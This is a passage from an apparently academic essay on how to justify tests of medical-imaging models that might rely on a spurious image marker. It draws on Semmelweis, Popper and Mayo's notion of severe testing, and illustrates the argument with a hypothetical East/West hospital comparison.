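An explanationist might reply that the justification comes mainly from the background knowledge used to choose the test. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent at East. A tester who knows that the marker is always on the left there, and that half the patients are healthy, can conclude that the model isn't relying only on the marker. A tester who picked East at random from a list would get the same score but couldn't draw that conclusion. So background knowledge does contribute to the justification.

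The tester's knowledge of East can't be the whole justification, though, because the tester would have the same knowledge if the model had scored 50 per cent. The tester uses that knowledge to interpret the score, which then gives the hospital a reason to accept or reject the model. Every experiment relies on background knowledge in this way.

How the tester thought of East is a separate matter. Philosophers of science have long distinguished finding a hypothesis from justifying it. In *Scientific Inquiry*, Hempel illustrates scientific testing with the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital. In 1844, 260 of the 3,157 mothers in one of its maternity divisions, or 8.2 per cent, died of childbed fever. One suggested cause was the fright women felt when a priest walked through the ward behind a ringing bell. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route,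 but the deaths continued. Changing the women's delivery position didn't help either.

Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis guessed that doctors' hands were carrying matter from corpses to the mothers. He made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorinated lime solution, and the death rate fell sharply. One of his guesses was far-fetched and another came from an accident, but neither fact affected the test results. He also prevented deaths well before anyone could explain the disease in terms of bacteria.

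### Why the dependence need not be circular

A test designed around a hypothesis is circular only if its result has to agree with that hypothesis. Expectations can mislead people. Popper remarks that most people who dissected the heart before William Harvey, who described the circulation of the blood, saw what they expected to see. But the guess about the priest failed its test, and so did all the word patterns that *UNMASK* edited out of film reviews.

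Every test assumes something. A tester who moves the marker assumes that the edit leaves the lungs unchanged, but can check this separately, for example by asking radiologists to read the edited films. Popper accepted that even simple observations involve interpretation and that investigators adopt any starting point at their own risk, but he held that they can test a theory relative to that starting point by trying to refute it.

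The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a failed attempt to refute a claim is good evidence for it only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. Grote and colleagues mention a proposal to use this standard for checking explanations of models, but it applies equally to tests of the models themselves.

Suppose a hospital will accept that a model doesn't simply use the marker if it classifies at least 80 of 100 randomly chosen films correctly. These are the chances of passing:

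| | At West | At East |
|---|---|---|
| Marker model | 99.9% | Less than one in a billion |
| Lung model | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A pass at West is no evidence for the claim, because the marker model would almost certainly have passed too, but a pass at East is very strong evidence. This difference depends on the hospitals, not on the tester's beliefs, so a tester who chose East by chance would have run a severe test without knowing it. To know that the test was severe, the tester would need to know how the marker relates to disease at East.

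Whether a test is severe also depends on the claim. A large random sample severely tests the claim that a model is at least 85 per cent accurate on a hospital's current films, whatever cues the model uses. Moving the marker severely tests the claim that the model doesn't rely on it. But nobody can design a severe test of the claim that a model will stay reliable through every future change, because nobody can predict how an unknown cue would behave in a given test. An explanationist who wanted to support that claim with an account of how the model works would first have to test the account severely, and would need a guess about how it might be wrong.
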